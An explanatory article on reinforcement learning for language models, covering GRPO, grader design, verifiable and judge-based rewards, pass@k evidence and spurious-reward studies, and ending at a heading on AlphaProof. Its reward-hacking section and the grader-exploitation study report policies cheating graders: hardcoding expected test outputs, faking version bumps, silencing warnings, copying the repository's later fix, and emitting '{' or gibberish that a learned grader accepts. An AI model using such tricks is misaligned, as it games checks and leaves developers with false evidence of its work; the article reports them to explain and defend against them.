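# Verifiable and fuzzy rewards in reinforcement learning for language models, and how training environments limit what is learned

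## How a language model learns from scored attempts

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts and adjusting the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. A pretrained model can produce many kinds of text, good and bad. Reinforcement learning changes how likely each kind is, and researchers still disagree about whether it can also give the model abilities it lacked after pretraining.

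The method came to prominence with o1, a model that OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with answers a program could check. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and start-ups for the research organisation Epoch AI. They report that laboratories have since extended the method to many other kinds of task, including office work, and that good tasks have become a bottleneck, because developers who lack them risk wasting much of the computing power they use for training. What a model can learn from a set of tasks depends on how the training loop works.

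### One bug, many attempts

Suppose a code repository, which holds a project's files and the history of changes to them, contains a bug. The *environment* is the setting in which the model acts. Here it is a computer holding the repository at the version with the bug, plus the actions open to the model: reading files, editing them, and running commands. The *task* is an instruction within that environment ("fix this bug") together with a *grader*, which turns the result into a score. In this example, the grader runs the project's tests. *SERA* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, gives the usual rule, taken from the benchmark SWE-bench, that a fix counts if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before. Many papers call the grader a verifier, and people draw the line between environment and task in different places.

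The model being trained is called the *policy*. It receives the instruction and works until it submits a fix or reaches its length limit. Each complete attempt is a *rollout*. The training system starts many rollouts from the same point, and they differ because the policy picks each token partly at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. In one rollout the policy edits the function that crashed, in another it adds a check for empty input, and in a third it misreads the error message and changes the wrong file. The grader scores them all. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, so that the tokens in the better rollouts become more likely and the tokens in the worse ones less likely. The loop then repeats with the altered policy.

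No one shows the policy a correct fix during training. This distinguishes the method from imitation, in which a model copies worked examples. It also makes the method more demanding, because the code has to run and something has to score it. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) noted that the training portion of SWE-bench contained real bug reports but no runnable environments or success signal, so it was useful only for imitation. Developers have since built many runnable environments. According to the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), the coding model Qwen3-Coder trained across 20,000 of them in parallel.

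### From scores to an update

A score by itself does not tell the algorithm what to reinforce. A pass on a task that the policy always passes carries no news, while a pass on a task it nearly always fails is worth a great deal. The algorithm needs a baseline. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which drops the second network and uses the average score of a whole group of attempts at the same task, the attempt being scored included. Each rollout receives an *advantage*:

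advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the policy attempts the bug eight times and two attempts pass. Score a pass 1 and a failure 0. The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation of a set of ones and zeros is the square root of the share of passes times the share of failures, here √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success therefore gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The two successes together pull exactly as hard in one direction as the six failures push in the other. (Software that uses the sample version of the standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, gives +1.62 and −0.54; *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

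The same calculation for other outcomes in a group of eight gives:

| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

In general, a success is weighted by the square root of the ratio of failures to successes, so rarer successes get more weight. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) uses this formula to criticize the algorithm for giving a correct answer reached by luck more weight than any routine success. Some researchers omit the division by the standard deviation for reasons like this. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that hard tasks with only a few correct attempts then count for less, though they may be the ones the model could learn the most from.

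In the basic version of GRPO, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If a successful fix included pointless file-reading, training reinforces the file-reading too, and the steps that helped can be distinguished only by averaging over many rollouts. The algorithm also limits how far one update can move the policy. With the usual setting, it stops reinforcing a token once the token's probability has risen by a fifth. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows that this limit restricts unlikely tokens the most. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one update, while a token already at 0.9 is effectively unrestricted, so rare behaviour grows slowly even when it succeeds.

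### When every attempt scores the same

If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. Other training methods in this family also need rewards that differ between attempts (talk published by AI Engineer, 2026).

Such groups are common. In one agent-training run in *Selective Rollout* (2026), about 40% of the rollouts in a batch had zero advantage. These rollouts also weaken the update, because the algorithm averages over the whole batch and still counts them in the denominator. If they make up half of a batch, the update shrinks by half. *DAPO* avoids this by sampling tasks until the batch contains only groups with mixed results. When this step was added to the method's other changes, accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 42% to 50%, the largest gain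 of any single change listed. The changes were added one after another, though, so the gain could have been different in another order.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that the share of problems on which every rollout failed correlated strongly with worse performance across training checkpoints (r = −0.86). This is at best suggestive evidence that all-failed groups cause poor results, since a weaker model will fail more problems whatever the cause of its weakness.

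The chance that a hard task produces a usable group depends on the number of attempts and the *pass rate*, the share of the policy's rollouts that succeed. With pass rate p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A task with a 2% pass rate yields a success about 15% of the time with eight attempts and about 73% of the time with 64. At a pass rate of 0.1%, 64 attempts yield a success only about 6% of the time, and an even chance requires nearly 700 attempts. Easy tasks can also produce unusable groups, because a policy that solves a task 95% of the time will pass all eight attempts in about two groups out of three. Task builders therefore aim for pass rates between these extremes.

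### What an environment cannot teach

This arithmetic limits what the policy can learn in three ways. The policy cannot learn behaviour it never tries. It cannot learn to prefer one behaviour to another if the grader gives both the same score. Training also provides no evidence about situations that the tasks never contain.

Researchers argue most about behaviour the policy never tries, because this case determines whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines the two possibilities precisely. Efficiency improves when the trained model more reliably solves a problem that the original model could already solve sometimes, and capability expands when it solves a problem that the original could not solve in any number of attempts. Because a language model assigns some tiny probability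 to almost any text, unlimited attempts would eventually produce almost any solution. Researchers therefore fix a number of attempts, k, and measure pass@k, the chance that at least one succeeds.

Results are mixed on whether training enables a model to solve problems it could not solve before. *What Broke & Why* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model and found that single-attempt accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points but pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, meaning that the untrained model solved more problems when each model had 64 attempts. *Ring-Zero* (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model and found that pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept climbing. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Training made some of them solvable,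 but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the total hides the gain.

Training does move the boundary of what the policy can solve, though probably not far. A policy that solves a problem 0.1% of the time will fail all of 256 attempts about three times in four, so some apparently new abilities may be old ones that were too rare to detect. Practical remedies make out-of-reach tasks just easy enough for the policy to solve sometimes. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the policy the opening part of a reference solution and varies its length to set the difficulty. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds a little guidance from a teacher on selected problems, enough for some attempts to succeed in a group where all would otherwise fail. Both methods rely on outside information that the policy would not have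 found by itself.

The grader limits what the model can learn. In the worked example, suppose one of the two passing fixes repairs the cause of the bug and the other adds a special case for the exact input that the test uses. Both receive +1.73. A researcher whom Barber and Denain interviewed made a milder version of this point, saying that many solutions pass the unit tests but some reflect better engineering trade-offs than others. Training cannot favour the better solutions because the score does not reflect the difference, and only a different grader would fix this, not more attempts or a cleverer policy.

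Training carries over to some degree to situations outside the training tasks. *DeepSeekMath* used only English questions related to two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH, for reinforcement learning, yet the model's score on the Chinese benchmark CMATH rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a very small model to answer questions with a search tool, using one collection of questions. The model's average accuracy across seven benchmarks, six of which were not used in training, rose from 9% to between 27% and 31% in the main comparison. Both papers tested tasks similar to the training tasks. For less similar tasks, the evidence is mostly testimony. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks do not transfer so well to other capabilities. According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, the AI researcher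 Andrej Karpathy said that models "fly" on what reinforcement learning covered and struggle outside it.

### From verifiable to fuzzy rewards

The explanation so far has assumed a grader that returns only pass or fail. A *verifiable reward* is a score that a fixed rule or program computes without any judgement at the time of scoring, for example by comparing a final number with an answer key or running a test suite or proof checker. A *fuzzy reward* depends on judgement, usually that of another language model acting as a *judge*. The judge may have a reference answer, a *rubric* (a list of weighted criteria, often written for that one task), or only a request to rate the response from one to ten. Cameron Wolfe's overview *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* shows that the two kinds of reward are related, because a verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check.

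Before verifiable rewards became common, developers mostly trained language models on human preferences. People picked the better of two responses, a separate reward model learned to predict their choices, and the language model was trained to earn high scores from the reward model. Developers still use this method for broad qualities such as helpfulness and style, although a reward model can end up rewarding surface features like length and formatting.

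Checkability is a matter of degree, and it depends as much on what the grader has available as on the task. The essay *Rethinking Verifiability* gives the example of competition mathematics, where checking an answer is trivial with the answer key and, without it, almost as hard as solving the problem. Similarly, a coding task is more checkable when it comes with test cases than when the grader must work out suitable tests from a written description. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) treats the choice between exact and learned checks as a practical one, with exact checks where the output permits them and learned checks where reference answers are missing or insufficient.

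A good score guarantees less as rewards become fuzzier. According to *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), when a check is only an approximate judgement of quality, choosing the outputs that pass it raises their expected quality but does not ensure that any one of them is right. "Verifiable" describes only how a score is produced, so a test suite that returns the same verdict every time may still test the wrong thing.

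### Verifier's law

If training needs scores, then tasks that are easy to score should be the ones on which AI improves fastest. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, turned this into a general claim. He starts from the observation that many tasks are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku takes a long time to fill in and moments to check; a large website takes a team of engineers years to write, and a layperson can quickly tell whether it works. His law holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he goes on to predict that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

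- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes seconds.
- Scale: many checks can run at the same time.
- Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

The essay's most useful point may be that people can make a task more verifiable by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests.

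The conditions on speed, scale and noise suit the training loop because the algorithm needs a great many scores, and each should carry information. The condition on ranking matters because a finer score can separate rollouts that a pass-or-fail score lumps together. The study of small search agents compared these two kinds of score. A reward for exact matches alone did worse than two rewards that gave partial credit in all three repeated runs, and it did worse even when the researchers measured exact matches. They suspect that partial credit creates more spread in the scores within each group, but did not establish this, and they used one small model and one body of training questions.

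Wei's evidence for the law as a whole is weaker. He points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he acknowledges that hard-to-verify benchmarks are less likely to become popular, so the sample leaves out most of the cases that could count against the law.

### When checking is the harder part

The main objection to building on this asymmetry is that checking is not always easier than solving, and Wei concedes much of this. Verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them, fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet that anyone can propose in a sentence would take years to test.

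The intuition that checking is easy owes much to NP, a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are, by definition, easy to check. Outside NP, checking a solution can be harder than producing one. For example, writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) connects the relative difficulty of the two with the number of right answers. If a question has exactly one, producing it is at least as hard as checking it. As right answers multiply, producing one gets easier, but the checker must still judge every borderline case correctly. Fixing a bug is a task of this kind, because many different patches would be acceptable.

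The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that coding models now produce complex candidate solutions without much difficulty, and that checking them reliably has become the harder problem. Evidence from other fields suggests that checking is easier. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the steps of their own solutions to frontier mathematics problems, and on all but a few problems they judged steps correctly more often than they had produced correct ones. This comparison somewhat favors checking, because random guessing would get half of all right-or-wrong verdicts correct but would not produce correct solution steps. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted the tool calls that models needed to find an answer on the web and to check one. Checking took fewer calls on most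 tasks, and the gap widened as tasks got harder.

These points narrow the range of tasks Wei's law applies to, but they don't refute it, because it covers only tasks that are easy to check. It is unclear how much valuable work meets his conditions. The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy grows more capable. If they are right, the amount of work that qualifies changes during training.

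### Grader errors and reward hacking

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, define a *false positive* as accepting an incorrect answer and a *false negative* as rejecting a correct one. In the repository, a patch that passes the tests but leaves the bug in place is a false positive. A sound repair that fails because a test requires the exact wording of an error message is a false negative. Both errors affect the advantage. If two of eight attempts pass, the bad patch gets an advantage of +1.73 and becomes more likely, while the sound one gets −0.58 and becomes less likely. The harm depends partly on whether the errors are random or systematic.

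*Reward hacking* means earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. It starts with false positives. When the grader wrongly accepts what a rollout did, training makes that behaviour more frequent, as it would a real solution. *Soft-SVeRL* describes exact rewards in mathematics and code as not directly manipulable by the policy, but this overstates how hard code rewards are to manipulate. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a paper on long programming tasks, describes ways an agent could cheat its graders, which gained a new check after each successful attack. An agent could write the expected outputs of a public test suite into its program, so the graders also run altered versions of those tests. It could change the version number in a configuration file without upgrading the software, so the graders query the running application for its version. It could switch off warnings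 about outdated code without updating the code, so the graders capture the warnings where configuration cannot silence them.

Barber and Denain heard of a simpler trick, in which a model asked to fix a bug finds the human programmers' fix in the repository's later history. Their interviewees ranked resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become less prone to it over the preceding year. One founder said that making an environment resistant takes "many many iterations".

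## Mathematics problems with a known final answer

Many mathematics problems have a single number or a short expression as their answer, so a program with the answer key can grade a solution almost instantly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made training with this kind of grading famous. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that they started from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, and skipped the usual stage in which a model first imitates worked solutions, because they suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried.

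### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

The policy was prompted to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its final answer between another. The score was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the key, and for mathematics the policy had to put that answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a rule could find it. (The training also included programming problems, which a compiler and tests graded.) The format reward depended only on whether the reasoning was inside its tags. Neither reward measured the quality of the reasoning.

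Each training step used 32 questions, and the policy produced 16 rollouts for each question. Over 10,400 steps this comes to about 5.3 million rollouts, but only 1.6 passes through the question set. Average accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's score. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. The responses also grew much longer, and the policy began to check its own work and try other approaches without having been shown how. When the researchers doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, accuracy and response length both jumped.

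The policy also picked up habits that did not affect its reward. Its solutions were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. For the successor model, DeepSeek-R1, the team added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance.

Guo and colleagues did not use a learned reward model for reasoning tasks. In their experience, policies learn to exploit such models during large-scale training, and retraining the reward model to keep up takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. They did use reward models to train DeepSeek-R1 on general requests, where no rule could grade the response. They limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

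Strong models now score so high on older benchmarks that these can hardly distinguish between them. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH dataset, R1-Zero scored 95.9% and the finished DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3%. Researchers still use MATH-500 heavily to study small models, and most of the evidence in the rest of this section comes from models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

### Matching an answer to the key

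The accuracy reward has to treat "1/2" and "0.5" as the same answer, even though they are different strings. A typical answer checker first extracts the final answer, for example by taking the contents of the last box. It then normalises that answer by stripping spaces, dollar signs and other formatting. Finally, it tests whether the result is equivalent to the answer key by comparing the two strings, allowing a small numerical tolerance, or using a computer algebra program to check whether the two expressions are equal. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, that the extraction step alone can change a model's score on MATH by up to 10 points.

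Rules of this kind rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones. A rule may fail to match 180 minutes with 3 hours, or 0.5π with 90°. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers on responses to problems from four training datasets. The standard was GPT-4o's verdicts, which agreed closely with human verdicts on 1,000 examples. When a checker accepted an answer, the answer was right more than 99% of the time. But the checkers accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, 78% on one of the harder datasets, and less than 60% on general science questions. The share of correct answers accepted also fell as the policy got stronger, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are longer and harder to match.

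Whether a checker accepts a correct answer can depend on how it is set up. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi summarise, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the key. The audit also found a rare false positive, in which a checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more. That checker would reward a policy for miscounting on those problems.

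Suppose a grader makes random errors, accepting a wrong answer with probability *a* and rejecting a correct one with probability *b*. A correct answer then earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong answer earns *a*, so the average gap between them, which training learns from, shrinks from 1 to 1 − *a* − *b*. Gupta and Joshi quote measurements that Cai and colleagues made on MATH-500. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which leaves a gap of about 0.90. A language model grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, which leaves a gap of about 0.50.

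A smaller gap mostly slows learning. In another experiment from the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, leaving a gap of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%, which the formula doesn't predict. Real rejections are also less random than these reversals, because they cluster on particular formats and on hard problems. In a study that repaired them, final accuracy rose from 51.82% to 54.46%.

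### When a model does the matching

One remedy is to have a language model compare the answer with the key, since it can recognise when two differently written answers mean the same thing. Huang and colleagues built a hybrid grader in which a small language model rechecks the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.0% on six mathematics benchmarks before training, 55.0% after training with the rules alone, and 57.3% after training with the hybrid, which took about a quarter longer.

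The researchers then trained the small model specifically to grade. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. It was better on every static measure but failed when used in reinforcement learning. After about 450 iterations, the rewards it gave rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same responses fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the grader marked correct. The best version of the policy from this run averaged 55.6%, barely better than with rules alone.

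Huang and colleagues then tested 13 kinds of trick on a range of graders. A trick they call answer explanation fooled Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 61.6% of the problems. The untrained version of their own grader accepted empty symbols such as "{" almost a quarter of the time, even though no policy had exploited this weakness in training. They suspect that their policies were too weak to find it. If so, a training run without exploitation is little evidence that the grader would be safe with a stronger policy. Graders that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool. One of them, xVerify-3B, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's average reward throughout a training run. The researchers think that tricks can steer a grader's written reasoning, and that training on bare verdicts teaches a grader to ignore surface features.

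Outside mathematics, developers often have reference answers but no workable rules for matching responses to them. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, trained a 7-billion-parameter grader to compare free-form answers with references written by experts, web users and other language models. The reward is the grader's estimated probability that the answer is correct. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained this way beat the ten times larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct by 8.6%, whereas results with rule-based rewards could get worse as the researchers added more free-form data from more fields. Reference answers in ordinary prose can therefore still support training. The case for the grader rests largely on the close agreement between strong language models and people about correctness when the models can see a reference answer. This agreement is a static measure, and Huang and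 colleagues found that a grader can improve on static measures while becoming easier to exploit.

### New ability or better reliability

R1-Zero's rise on AIME could reflect new ability or only better reliability, and average accuracy can't tell these apart. Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, is more informative, but running exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate. Researchers therefore generate a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts drawn from the n would include a correct one:

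pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the result is averaged over all problems. With two correct attempts out of eight, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure to compare models before and after training. Their main mathematics comparison covered Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, all trained by another team with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. The trained models were ahead in every comparison with one attempt, but the original models caught up and passed them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same for programming and visual problems.

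They also ran their own training, using Qwen2.5-7B and 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. The scores below, in percent, are for 821 Omni-MATH problems that they held back and for MATH-500:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
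| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 on Omni-MATH rose by about 3 points and pass@256 fell by more than 4. Three of the six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared matched or slightly exceeded the original model at pass@256. The narrowing seems to be an effect of continued training more than an automatic result of reinforcement learning.

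The specific problems each model solved are perhaps more informative than the averages. On AIME 2024, the original Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the original had missed but failed on four that the original had solved. Yue and colleagues conclude from results like these that the original model sets the upper limit on what current training can achieve.

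One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts might guess the right number. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. The original model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and for five of six on AIME. This mostly answers the objection, but people reading solutions can miss errors too. In one AIME solution that the paper prints as correct, the original model gives the sum of 195, 367, 562 and 900 as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 plus twice 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer is right. A grader that checks only the final answer would reward these errors along with the rest of the solution.

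Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) report the opposite result in *ProRL*. When they trained for longer and on more varied tasks, reinforcement learning did expand what the model could solve. Longer training can't be the whole explanation, because it led to worse results in the table above. The choice of tasks probably explains more, for three reasons.

A benchmark can reveal new abilities only if the original model leaves some problems unsolved. Qwen2.5-7B solves 96.2% of MATH-500 within 256 attempts, so training could raise that figure by at most 3.8 points.

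The training problems also limit what the policy can learn. GRPO provides no learning signal on a problem that the policy always fails, so the policy can learn to solve such a problem only through skills it gains on problems it sometimes solves. GSM8K and MATH contain few kinds of problem that Qwen2.5 models handle badly, so training on them mostly makes the models more reliable at methods they already know. A wider mix is more likely to include tasks that the original model solves only occasionally. The teacher's guidance in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* serves the same purpose.

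Repetition may matter too. Yue and colleagues used 128 problems per step, so 450 steps amount to nearly 29 passes through their 2,000 problems, compared with 1.6 for R1-Zero. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but only from 25.1% to 28.3% on the held-out problems, so the policy was by then largely learning the particular problems it trained on. The early rise and later levelling-off of pass@k in *Ring-Zero* fit this account fairly well. None of these results isolates the effect of task choice, which would require varying the tasks while keeping everything else fixed.

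Distillation, which trains a model to copy a stronger one, does extend the range of problems the model can solve. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, and the distilled model solved more problems at every number of attempts. This shows that pass@k can detect new ability. But distillation brings in knowledge from a teacher, which reinforcement learning on an answer key does not.

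Better reliability is quite useful even if the model can't solve any new problems. A student who gets 256 answers from a model, one of them right, still has to work out which one it is. Generating many answers is useful mainly when something can check them automatically, as a test suite can for code.

### Gains from meaningless rewards

Another result casts doubt on how much the reward contributes. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model Alibaba specialised for mathematics, with several kinds of reward and measured the gain on MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards, which are unrelated to the response, added 21.4. According to the first version of the paper, rewarding incorrect answers added 24.1 points and rewarding only the format added 13.8.

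Shao and colleagues trace the gain from random rewards to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a token's probability. Without clipping, random rewards should cancel out over many rollouts, since good and bad responses are equally likely to be rewarded. Clipping restricts unlikely tokens far more than likely ones, so the updates tend to favour what the model was already likely to write. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote its solutions in the style of a computer program, without running any code, and these solutions were more often correct. Their share rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards. Llama3 and OLMo2, models from Meta and the Allen Institute for AI, often gained nothing, presumably because they had no equally useful tendency for training to amplify.

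Part of the explanation may be that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found similar gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but little or no benefit for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It attributes the difference to contamination, meaning that benchmark problems had leaked into the Qwen model's pretraining data. The most striking evidence, quoted by Gupta and Joshi, is that when given only the opening part of MATH-500 questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to locate the parts of the network through which spurious rewards trigger memorised answers. But it counts questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, so it assumes much of what it sets out to explain.

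Contamination doesn't seem to account for everything. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that spurious rewards can help without it. They confirm that clipping makes the policy's choices more predictable under random rewards, but find that greater predictability alone is not enough to raise accuracy. The preference for code doesn't fully explain the gains either. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of reasoning task, though it almost never wrote code. The effect also depends on the prompts. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the prompts were mathematics problems. With general chat prompts, the model's MATH score hardly changed and its score on AMC, another competition benchmark, fell.

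A more mundane explanation is that many of these papers measured the starting model badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than official or standardised evaluations did. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when tested properly. The errors included using the wrong prompt format, extracting answers poorly, and setting the length limit too low. If training mainly teaches a model to finish its response and box the final answer, a better prompt could do the same without any training.

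*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) contains good evidence for this. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training, a larger gain than random rewards produced. The paper also reports that as many as a fifth of this model's MATH-500 responses ended in repetition, which can stop a checker from finding an answer, compared with about 2% for a small Llama model. Still, training on the one example beat every result from prompting alone, so better formatting doesn't explain the entire gain from training.

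A useful comparison of rewards therefore includes a model trained on random rewards as well as the untrained model. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points and random rewards added 21.4, a difference of 7.7 points. A new reward that added 20 points to the same model's score would have added less than random rewards did. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including such controls and testing several families of models.

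The same caution applies to the other results in this section. Huang and colleagues compared two working graders on the same policy and the same problems, so their 2.3-point difference doesn't depend on how well they measured the untrained model. However, most of their evidence comes from one Qwen model. Yue and colleagues report a rise from 34.5% to 74.4% on MATH-500 in 150 steps, but this probably includes a good deal of learning to format an answer, since they tested the original model without worked examples and noticed that it often produced unformatted or nonsensical responses.

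## Mathematical proofs checked by a program or graded by a model

A solution can reach the right final answer through bad reasoning, like the AIME solution in the previous section whose two errors cancelled out. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs. These models are also poor at judging proofs, and often accept ones with obvious flaws.

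Many theorems have no final answer to match, because the task gives the statement in advance and only the argument can be right or wrong. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) uses the example of proving that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true because the polynomial equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). The paper also presents a flawed proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0, but still reaches the required conclusion. A grader has to read the steps to tell this proof from a correct one.

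According to a July 2025 OpenAI statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, experts take hours to grade proofs for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), while AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Reinforcement learning can need millions of scores, so developers have to automate the grading. They can require the policy to write proofs that a program can check, or train a model to grade proofs written in ordinary language.

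### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. The author writes the theorem as a formal statement and the proof as code, and Lean checks that every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. In the polynomial example, Lean would reject the false factorisation because the two expressions are not equal. If the whole proof compiles, the formal statement follows from the axioms, so whether it compiles is a verifiable reward.

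The grader still has to forbid Lean's keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof, and any axioms the file adds. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes an outside check of a Lean proof as compiling the code in a clean environment, auditing its imports and axioms, and confirming that the formal statement is the intended one. Software can do the first two steps, but the last needs a person (or a model) who knows what the mathematician meant. If someone had formalised the polynomial example for whole numbers instead of real numbers, Lean would accept a proof of that easier theorem.

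### How AlphaProof learned from Lean

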